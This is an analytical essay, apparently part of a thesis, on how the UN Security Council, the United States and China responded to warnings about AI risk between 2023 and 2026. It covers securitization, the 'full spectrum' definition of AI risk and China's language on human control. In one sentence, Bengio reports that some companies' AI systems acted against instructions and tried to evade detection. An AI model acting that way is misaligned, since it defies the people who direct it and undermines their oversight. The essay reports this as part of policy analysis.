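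Mozambique's condition put the burden of proof on the people giving the warning, whereas the March letter had put it on developers. The minister did not say what evidence would be enough. Asking for evidence first is sensible with most alarming claims, but less so with a danger that may give no clear sign until it is too late to negotiate a treaty.

Ecuador's ambassador told the Council that the "robotization of conflicts" posed "an existential challenge that the Council cannot neglect". The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the meeting, gives the interpreter's stronger English wording, that the Council "ignores" the challenge "at its peril". The ambassador wanted a legally binding international framework and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that people could not adequately control.

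But he ended closer to the scientists' warning. He described the alignment problem as how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced the same question. Ecuador's speech therefore went beyond autonomous weapons, but it stopped short of endorsing the extinction warning.

Albania's ambassador distanced himself from the gravest warnings, describing those who warned of risks to civilization as "more alarmist". But he agreed with one of their main premises, that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models reach their results, and said this rightly raised serious questions. He was more worried about people who would deliberately misuse AI, including governments that already spread false information and interfered in other countries' elections.

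### Why Brazil and Ghana preferred the General Assembly

Brazil's ambassador began by reading a paragraph about AI and security, then said that ChatGPT had written it. He then made the day's most direct objection to treating AI as a security matter. He said the Council should stay ready to respond to incidents involving AI but, using the theorists' term, urged members to be "careful not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Council.

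He argued that it was premature to see AI mainly as a question of peace and security because, unlike many technologies that affect security, it had developed mostly for civilian use, and its largest effects on society would probably come from peaceful uses. AI also affected every part of life, he said, so the discussion needed a wide range of views. He considered the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, better suited to a long and structured debate. He pointed to an Assembly working group on the security of information technology, which was open to every state and had made progress despite hostility among the major powers.

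Brazil had taken the same position on cyberattacks. According to Security Council Report, Brazilian diplomats had argued two months earlier that another forum in the Council could make it harder to agree on a single set of global norms.

Brazil still saw dangers in AI. Its ambassador said that AI could "remake and break our societies", and he wanted a stern warning about combining it with weapons of mass destruction. He noted with alarm that computer systems had designed new poisonous compounds within hours. His position is close to that of the Copenhagen scholars who distrust securitization and prefer ordinary politics.

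Ghana's ambassador said that writing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the rest of the UN's members had an equal stake in how the technology developed. He added that it would be difficult to limit AI without a global consensus. He compared AI weapons to the atomic bomb, saying that each state's attempt to gain an advantage with the bomb had led others to cancel that advantage. He proposed that, in the meantime, states voluntarily tell one another about their AI-enabled military systems.

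Both countries had an interest in this answer, since neither has a veto in the Council and each has one vote in the Assembly, like every other member. Security Council Report points out, however, that the Assembly's consensus procedures can take a long time and produce only the minimum that everyone will accept, while the Council can bind states if no permanent member objects. A government that believed catastrophe was a few years away would probably not choose the Assembly. Brazil and Ghana were planning for a long process, which is much closer to riskification or ordinary politics than to an emergency response.

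### Russia's case against the meeting

Dmitry Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. He said Britain's concept note for the meeting only listed technological trends and gave no concrete arguments linking AI to international peace. He argued that experts first had to establish what the risks were and how large, which would probably take years, and that specialised forums were already working on this.

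Polyanskiy had also asked a chatbot whether AI threatened peace and security. It listed three possible threats (cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation) but said AI could also have positive effects. From this he concluded that linking AI in general with threats to peace was "somewhat artificial" and that artificial intelligence "agrees with us", although the chatbot's answer fits Britain's side of the argument better.

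He then described a different threat, which he said came from "unscrupulous champions of AI" in Western democracies, whose intelligence services interfered with technology companies and whose platforms suppressed inconvenient truths. He added that a handful of companies and states were taking most of the wealth. Earlier in the meeting, France's ambassador had made the reverse accusation, citing the disinformation that accompanied Russia's war against Ukraine. Both speakers described the threat as a rival's misuse of AI.

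Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, wanted states to take the lead in regulating AI and companies to obey national law wherever they operated. He opposed "supranational oversight bodies" and rules that one state imposed on others. This position still allowed a UN body to share research, but it meant that a permanent member opposed any agency with authority over governments. Such an agency would have been the version of a UN body that came closest to an extraordinary measure.

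### Misuse, bias and weapons

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke about the harm people might do with AI, which could spread false information, amplify bias and inequality, strengthen cyberattacks and worsen human rights abuses. He said no state should use it to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He described voluntary guidelines for companies and invited other countries to endorse an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He did not mention loss of control over advanced systems. He was more open than Polyanskiy to a role for the Council and welcomed further discussion of when and how it should act against governments or armed groups that misused the technology.

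China's ambassador spoke of keeping AI under human control and demanded equal access to the technology. The six remaining members focused on familiar security problems.

| Member | Dangers the speaker stressed | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Rulers and terrorists misusing AI | "Instead of worrying, deal with it": human-centred rules, and AI tools for the Council's own work |
| United Arab Emirates | Extremist propaganda, attacks on infrastructure, bias | Agreed rules "before it is too late", but no overregulation |
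| Switzerland | Cyber operations, disinformation, bias | A common framework; Council monitoring guided by the General Assembly |
| France | Cyberattacks, changes in warfare, disinformation | Standards through the UN; a framework for autonomous weapons |
| Malta | Cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons; common global standards |
| Gabon | Terrorists, hackers and criminal networks | A UN regulatory framework with control mechanisms |

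Many of these speakers wanted the UN to use more AI. Switzerland's ambassador described a prototype that researchers in Zurich were building for the UN's crisis centre, and Gabon's ambassador saw a use for AI in monitoring ceasefires and detecting mines. Ghana's ambassador credited AI with helping the peace process in Libya, where the UN had used it to gauge public reactions to policies. Governments can hold these hopes and still fear advanced AI, but little in the speeches suggests that the speakers believed humanity's survival was at stake.

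Most of the Council accepted the narrower claim that AI matters for international security in July 2023, with Russia dissenting. Almost everyone agreed that AI could make existing security problems worse, and many insisted on human control over weapons. The dangers they described were to civilians, elections, peacekeepers and the stability of states, all of which the Council already knew how to discuss. Only Mozambique and Ecuador addressed whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and Mozambique's answer was conditional and Ecuador's partial.

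### Later meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

Council members returned to AI about once or twice a year. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation. The United States convened a formal briefing in December 2024, and Greece, France and South Korea arranged an informal meeting in April 2025. In September 2025 South Korea held the first open debate on AI, a format in which countries outside the Council can also speak. Security Council Report lists these meetings, and none of the titles refers to extinction or loss of control.

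By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments in general. Switzerland drafted it, and all fifteen members had to consent. In it, members committed to "take into account scientific advances more systematically", where appropriate and within the Council's mandate. Earlier drafts apparently also encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on particular crises and mentioned expert advice for the Council. Negotiators removed both passages, along with a reference to anticipating the effects of science.

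That is a small result, but the Council is normally slow. It first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and did not pass a resolution on them until 2013. During those years, the General Assembly agreed on a programme of action, and the Council imposed arms embargoes in particular conflicts. Security Council Report suggests this division of labour as a possible model for cyber threats. A similar arrangement for AI would give Brazil and Ghana much of what they asked for. The Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

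The United States had not challenged the existential claim in 2023, but it did so publicly after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. At the September 2025 debate, Yoshua Bengio warned the Council about loss of human control, and Guterres said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". The American representative answered that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endangered progress.

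On the last day of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace. The other eleven Council members did not join the statement. It promised continued attention to the subject but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes this caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. Members also disagreed about technology in negotiations on other subjects. In September 2026, for example, they were reportedly at odds over wording on new technology in a draft statement on terrorism (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

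Later that month France convened a high-level meeting at which the warnings were far more direct than in 2023. Bengio told members that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, which is close to the burden of proof the March 2023 letter had proposed. Amodei named two major risks, loss of control and misuse. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

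In July 2023, the loss of control was a forecast. By September 2026, Bengio could point to incidents, though they fell well short of showing that AI could destroy humanity. Mozambique, which had asked for credible evidence, was no longer on the Council. The permanent members still disagreed in much the same ways. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that the White House official Michael Kratsios said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, while the French foreign minister called for common rules and a global system of governance within the UN.

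Guterres addressed the Council on technology again on 24 November 2026. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of checking its risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He singled out three risks to peace. The first two, AI on the battlefield and the spread of falsehoods, had also been prominent in his July 2023 speech.

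## The United States: a wider definition of AI risk

In July 2023 the American representative told the Security Council about the harm people might do with AI, without mentioning extinction. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit. She accepted that AI could endanger humanity, but argued that governments should worry just as seriously about the harm it was already doing to individual people.

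### From bioweapons to a cancelled health plan

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) named cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons formulated with AI's help as examples of the gravest threats. She said people often called these the "existential threats of AI" "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence ...", and that they demanded global action.

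In both examples, people use AI as a weapon. Harris did not mention the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI, which Sunak had warned about six days earlier and the signers of the March letter had also feared. She therefore accepted a narrower danger to humanity than they did. She also said the bioweapons could endanger "the lives of millions", which would be a catastrophe but not human extinction.

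She then turned to threats that were "currently causing harm" and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an older man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his healthcare plan, or for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. She asked the same about a young father's family when he is imprisoned because biased facial recognition misidentified him, and about democracy when people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because AI has flooded them with falsehoods.

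Harris ended this part of the speech by proposing to define AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

This was a counterframe, a rival description of an issue that changes what the threat is, who is threatened or what should be done. Most counterframes compete with the original claim, but Harris included it in a longer list of risks.

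Her four questions are not equally convincing. Humanity is not the only possible referent object, so she can reasonably ask whose existence is at stake. A democracy can end while all its citizens survive, and a sick man who loses his insurance may die. The wrongful imprisonment is a terrible injustice, but the family continues to exist, so "existential" there means something closer to "devastating".

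### The case for the full spectrum

Harris's definition mattered because both governments were founding institutes with "AI safety" in their names, and officials there would have to decide what to test and whom to hire. If safety meant only preventing human extinction, the institutes would not be responsible for dealing with a biased facial recognition system, and possibly no one else would be either.

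Governments also know more about the harms that Harris described. They can count wrongful arrests, find the fault that caused them and check whether a new rule reduces the number, none of which is possible with extinction. A government that learns to inspect AI systems for familiar problems might be better prepared for unfamiliar ones. Some remedies also overlap, since testing a model before release may reveal that it discriminates or that it can help someone make a weapon.

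Another argument concerns fairness. According to The National (2023), a White House official said that Harris's "core questions" for developers would include who reaps the rewards of rapid adoption and who "suffers the harms most acutely". A warning on behalf of all humanity can hide differences in who benefits and who is harmed. Hobson and Corry worried similarly about people who claim to speak for the species.

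Harris's wider definition of AI risk still included threats to all of humanity, so she could defend it to a scientist who feared extinction. People could accept it without believing that the risk of extinction is small.

The definition's main weakness is that it does not rank the dangers. An official with a fixed budget has to choose between auditing insurance algorithms and testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, and the phrase "the full spectrum" does not help with that choice. The definition also groups harms that can be partly repaired, as when a court releases and compensates an innocent man, with extinction, which cannot be repaired.

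Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, told reporters at Bletchley that the distinction between present and future dangers was "overblown", because companies were already training models that in some cases were fifty times more powerful than existing ones. He saw the dangers that Britain had put on the agenda as near-term risks too.

### Did Harris dilute the warning or endorse it?

Harris's speech can be read as diluting the warning by presenting individuals and democracy, rather than humanity, as what was under threat. The extinction statement in May drew much of its force from ranking one danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Harris called a cancelled health plan "existential". If every harm is called existential, governments can no longer use the word to decide what to do first.

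The initiatives she announced support this reading. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists draft rules for the government's own use of AI, with impact assessments and a way for people to appeal. Thirty countries had endorsed an American declaration on military AI, and ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to causes such as protecting democracy and workers' rights. The list also includes a virtual hackathon to block robocalls that use cloned voices. The new institute was the main item clearly relevant to the gravest risks, since its staff would evaluate "dangerous capabilities", but they would also write guidance on watermarks and discrimination.

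The White House's press summary of the speech, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, also stressed the ways AI was already harming people, and it left out her sentence about the existence of humanity.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, had the opposite complaint. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, he pointed out that Sunak had at least mentioned the experts who doubted the risk, whereas Harris "offered no such caveats". Castro feared that policymakers would stop funding a technology they believed might destroy the world. He thought the United States had the most to lose because most signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had no frontier AI companies for future rules to restrict.

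Castro is right about the missing caveat. Sunak and von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement and credited it to experts. Harris also began by reporting what others called the threats, but by adding "of course" and "without question" she endorsed the claim. However, Castro's quotation omits the words "often referred to as", which makes Harris sound blunter than she was. Castro was also objecting mainly to speculation about superintelligent machines, while Harris had spoken of weapons used by people, a danger that many sceptics of superintelligence accept.

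Both readings are partly correct because they concern different parts of a securitizing move. Harris accepted that there was a threat to humanity, with fewer reservations than Sunak, but she did not accept that it should come before other dangers. She also didn't ask for any measures that only a threat to human survival could justify. To someone who wanted emergency action, this was a polite refusal. Castro, who wanted the American government to stay away from the subject, thought that even accepting the threat went too far.

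### Who was to lead on AI safety

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on Monday 30 October. On Wednesday Harris gave her speech, and she and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the US AI Safety Institute. Sunak had promised the "world's first" such institute six days earlier. Harris joined the summit on Thursday.

The timing of Harris's speech was deliberate. The Washington Times (2023) reported on 26 October, the day Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, that she would give a "major policy speech". In a Politico report from the first day of the summit, reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024), White House officials said that Harris had pressed colleagues since June to finish the executive order as fast as possible, because she did not like to arrive on foreign trips "empty handed". Her aides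 said she meant to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. An official told The National that the purpose was to "re-assert US global leadership on AI".

Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum"* (2023) reported that some executives and lawmakers in Britain suspected Washington of trying to overshadow the summit. Harris had also invited research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. A source in Britain's technology department said the flurry of American policy was not necessarily bad, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

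Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, called the timing "insensitive" in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Raimondo told the summit that countries had to work together on global problems but "will compete as nations". Britain's AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total.

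Both governments denied any tension. A British official told Bloomberg that the US had shared its plan for an institute months earlier and had timed the announcement for the summit. If so, Sunak probably knew that a second institute was coming when he announced the first. He told Harris that afternoon that her speech was "incredibly significant", according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023).

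There is good evidence of rivalry over leadership, but much less evidence that the Americans wanted the summit to fail. The rivalry makes the full-spectrum definition harder to interpret, because a White House that wanted to lead had a reason to offer its own definition of AI safety, whatever it believed about extinction. However, Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights groups about AI in July, so her interest in everyday harms predated the summit.

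### Vance in Paris

Harris's definition remained official American rhetoric for little more than a year. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and on 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the second successor to the Bletchley summit. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance told the delegates that he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the theme he associated with the Bletchley meeting.

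He set out four priorities: keeping American AI the world's "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of "ideological bias", and using it to create jobs. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly benefit the companies already ahead. The line that drew the most attention, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

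Vance rejected the warnings of extinction and also disagreed with Harris about other dangers of AI. Harris had called AI-driven disinformation existential for democracy. Vance spoke of "so-called misinformation", which he treated as a pretext for censorship, and worried more about governments stopping adults from reading opinions the government disapproves of. Harris had asked about a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, while Vance was concerned about ideological bias.

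Vance left some room for caution. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, quotes him as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Some people who shared Harris's concern about present harms welcomed the change. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, argued that policymakers in 2023 had been embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a flexible term that let them discuss real risks while placating people worried about extinction. This plausibly describes what Harris did, although she broadened the term openly. MacCarthy hoped governments would now concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation, but feared they might neglect algorithmic bias along with extinction. Neither the United States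 nor Britain signed the Paris summit's final statement.

### The American position in 2026

The administration now describes AI mainly as a race. Its official website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a contest for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. At the Security Council in September 2025, the American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'", and a year later the president was asked about them.

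Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, writing that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After a week of such warnings from inside the industry, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win, and he put its lead over China at about a year.

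Trump's answer comes close to national securitization, with China as the threat. The Truthdig opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that officials who treat American primacy as a security imperative can oppose any slowdown on strategic grounds. But much of the race language is about money and standards, so it is also ordinary industrial policy.

Vance has been less consistent. In early September he said he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around AI (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). Two weeks later he called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). This suspicion resembles his argument in Paris that rules would protect the leading firms.

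At the end of the month Vance complained of "doomerism". In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he said that many Americans think of AI as Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that this is "just not gonna happen". He did call cyber capability the "most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far. Harris had named AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat to humanity's existence, but Vance saw them as a problem that technology companies could solve with better defences. He wanted to try competition and existing product liability law before any large new set of rules.

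On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Less than a year earlier, Hinton and Bengio had used almost the same word for a technology they wanted to prohibit.

Trump and the leading AI companies also signed an accord that week. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that it relies on voluntary safeguards, testing by the companies and third-party reviews, with no new federal mandates. In 2023 Harris called similar voluntary commitments "an initial step", arguing that some technology companies put profit before safety when governments do not regulate them.

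Officials still disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow development. A task force that includes both camps has 120 days to advise the president and adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that the members had to take Americans' anxieties about AI seriously, but that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win".

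## China: control over AI, equal access and opposition to exclusive clubs

When American officials speak of winning the AI race, they mean beating China. The Chinese government responded to the warnings about AI at the Security Council in July 2023, in a policy document in October and at Bletchley in November. Each time, it argued that people must keep control of AI and defended every country's right to develop the technology.

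### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, began his July speech with worries other members shared, such as privacy, false information and lost jobs. According to the UN Security Council's English record, he used the phrase "significant threat to international peace and security" only for terrorists and extremists who misuse AI.

He then said more about control than the American or British speakers did. He said AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries", so governments needed ethical rules and laws to stop it from "running away from us like a wild horse". He called safety "the bottom line". He wanted states to set up warning and response systems, and to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. He also wanted them to test AI throughout its life cycle, so that humankind could "press the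 pause button at critical moments".

Zhang's "pause button" meant the ability to stop a system in an emergency, whereas the signers of the March letter wanted companies to stop training new ones. The Chinese mission's English version has "stop button", which fits his meaning better. That version appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on AI. Zhang came closest to asking for restraint when he said that leading companies should avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences. He did not say which technologies or who would enforce the rule.

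Zhang then said that "certain developed countries" were seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. He did not name the United States, but it had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips nine months earlier. In this counterframe, the danger comes from a powerful state, and the victims are the countries it shuts out. Zhang gave it the same rank among his principles as the danger of losing control.

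He was cautious about institutions. He said that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study" and that the UN should have the central coordinating role, but that each country should govern AI according to its own "national conditions". He suggested that the Security Council study how AI affects conflicts. He also said China had raised AI with the Council in 2021, at an informal meeting on emerging technologies.

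### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Five days later Zhang, China's permanent representative to the UN, asked the UN to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called the initiative China's most comprehensive document on international AI governance up to then.

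The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) states in its preamble that AI brings "unpredictable risks" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". The same day, a ministry spokesperson referred to "hard-to-predict risks" that required a global response (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). This language comes close to making humanity the referent object, the thing presented as under threat. But the Initiative never mentions extinction or catastrophe, and it mostly describes humanity as the beneficiary of AI.

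Eleven proposals follow, and only one mentions human control. It calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, and for developers to make AI more explainable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Another calls for states to work together against misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.

Several other proposals concern power between states. China wanted companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, and nobody to use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". It called for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a description that closely fits the American controls on chips.

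In its last proposal, China supported discussions within the UN about "an international institution to govern AI". Guterres had wanted something similar, and such an institution was a large part of the remedy that came with the warnings. But another of China's proposals asks for consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies". An institution run on those terms could share research and train officials, but it could hardly inspect a laboratory if the host government objected.

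The request for control also conflicts with the request for access. China wanted developers to make AI technologies available "under open-source terms", which helps countries that cannot build their own. But once a company releases a model openly, anyone can keep a copy, and no government can switch off all the copies. Zhang's button would work only on systems that somebody still controls. The drafters did not address this problem.

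### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit's opening session on 1 November, the day China signed the Bletchley Declaration. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that he called for testing based on risk levels and said the aim should be that "AI always remains under human control". Reuters also quoted him as saying that large and small countries alike "have equal rights to develop and use AI".

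Nearly all of this repeated the Initiative, some of it word for word. Wu's government had published the Initiative two weeks earlier, so China had already accepted before Britain's summit that people might lose control of AI.

Chinese state media stressed the parts about development. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation asked for better management of technological risks and more representation for developing countries, but omits the line about human control. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), in the state-owned China Daily, also omits that line, though it includes Wu's request that the Global South have more say. British and American readers of the Reuters report thus saw a somewhat more worried official than readers of the Chinese accounts did.

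| Statement in 2023 | On keeping control of AI | On access, sovereignty and trade |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, 18 July | Prevent risks beyond human control; warning systems; a way to stop AI at critical moments | Rules suited to each country; no "exclusive small clubs" or obstruction of others' technology |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October | Testing by level of risk; AI always under human control | Equal rights to develop AI; open-source sharing; no coercive measures against supply chains |
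| Wu Zhaohui, 1 November | Testing by level of risk; AI always under human control | Equal rights; shared knowledge; more say for developing countries |

### Chinese scientists went further

Several prominent Chinese scientists warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but their government did not. TechNode (2023) counted three among the first signatories of the extinction statement in May: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, who warned the Security Council of extinction seven weeks later.

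In October, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu, and Yao is a Tsinghua computer scientist who, like Bengio, holds a Turing Award. CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, published the participants' statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) the day before the Bletchley summit. Yi Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed the statement.

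They wrote that future systems might "escape human control altogether" and that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text is firmer, using *jiang* (将, "will") where the English has "may". The translator may not have intended the difference, but Chinese readers read the stronger claim.

The signers' requests were also much more exact than the Initiative. They wanted governments to:

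- register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- monitor large data centres and require independent audits;
- define red lines, and shut down at once any system that crosses one, together with all its copies;
- make developers prove to regulators, during training and before release, that the most advanced models would not cross them.

The scientists also asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Chinese officials had called for human control in general terms, while the scientists described what governments would have to do to keep it, including with open models.

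Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that month with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). In a passage that Concordia AI quoted, the paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, and that this could end in the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

It is hard to say how independent these scientists were. Two of the paper's other Chinese authors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on an expert committee on AI governance at the science ministry. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that he would not be surprised if the authors had cleared the paper with officials first. Drexel was guessing, and permission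 to publish the paper would not mean that officials agreed with it. China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, but Concordia AI noted that these rules did not focus on the safety of frontier models.

Scientists who fear an AI catastrophe can also share the government's grievances. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) criticised countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". They argued that such measures make other countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Their complaint resembles Zhang Jun's, but they gave people who worry about losing control of AI a reason to oppose the chip controls.

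### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In their statement, the scientists ask for audits of developers' "information security and model safety". The Chinese version uses *anquan* for both.

English speakers at a summit on AI safety mostly had in mind systems that cause harm by malfunctioning, escaping control or helping someone build a weapon. Chinese regulators use *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", more broadly. In October 2023 a national standards committee published draft *anquan* requirements for generative AI. According to Concordia AI, they list 31 kinds of problem, including discrimination, commercial violations and content that offends "socialist core values". A company would have to put 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to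 at least 90% of them. Nothing in the draft was about losing control of advanced AI. A researcher who counted Chinese rules on AI *anquan* as responses to the extinction warnings would therefore include many rules about censorship.

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 shows how easily a speaker can use the word *anquan* to move from one subject to another. The second point of the official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), contains the word five times. Xi begins by demanding that AI be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. By the end of the paragraph, he is asking countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. In English he seems to change topic halfway through, from AI to American trade policy, but in Chinese the whole paragraph is about *anquan*.

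In the last sentence, Xi also objects to national securitization. Brazil had warned the Council in 2023 against treating AI too much as a security matter. Xi's objection is narrower, since he wants AI governed as a danger to everyone but not treated as a weapon in a contest between states.

### Why Beijing engaged

Chinese officials may have meant what they said about losing control. Henshall reported that some Chinese academics and politicians were increasingly worried about advanced AI. The best evidence from 2023 is a domestic rule that had little value as a message to foreign audiences. In October, the science ministry and nine other departments finalized a system of ethics reviews, which took effect in December. It requires independent experts to review some projects before development begins, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Concordia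 AI found it unusual for a Chinese rule to cover research and development, and cautioned that its importance would depend on enforcement.

Official speeches are weaker evidence of concern, because any government can say that people should control AI. Hardly anyone disagrees, and saying so commits the government to nothing. China also did not slow its own work on AI. Its 2017 plan aimed to make it a world leader in AI by 2030, and Zhang cited that plan with pride in July.

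China's wish to help write the rules explains more of the wording. Its invitation to Bletchley was not certain, and Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised him for inviting it. Days after the summit, a commentary in China Daily (2023) argued that anyone with a basic knowledge of AI would know that such meetings needed China. The wealthy democracies of the G7, which does not include China, had just announced their own code of conduct for AI. In a UN body that works by consensus, nobody could outvote Beijing, and developing countries would have reason to support a government that spoke up for their access to the technology. Language about human control also required little of China and could help it get into a safety summit.

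The third possibility is that China used the subject against American chip controls. The United States announced tighter controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi presented the Initiative the next day. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials must have drafted eleven proposals well before then, and the original controls were a year old. The content is better evidence, because all three Chinese statements defended equal access, and Drexel took Wu's line about equal rights as an allusion to the export restrictions.

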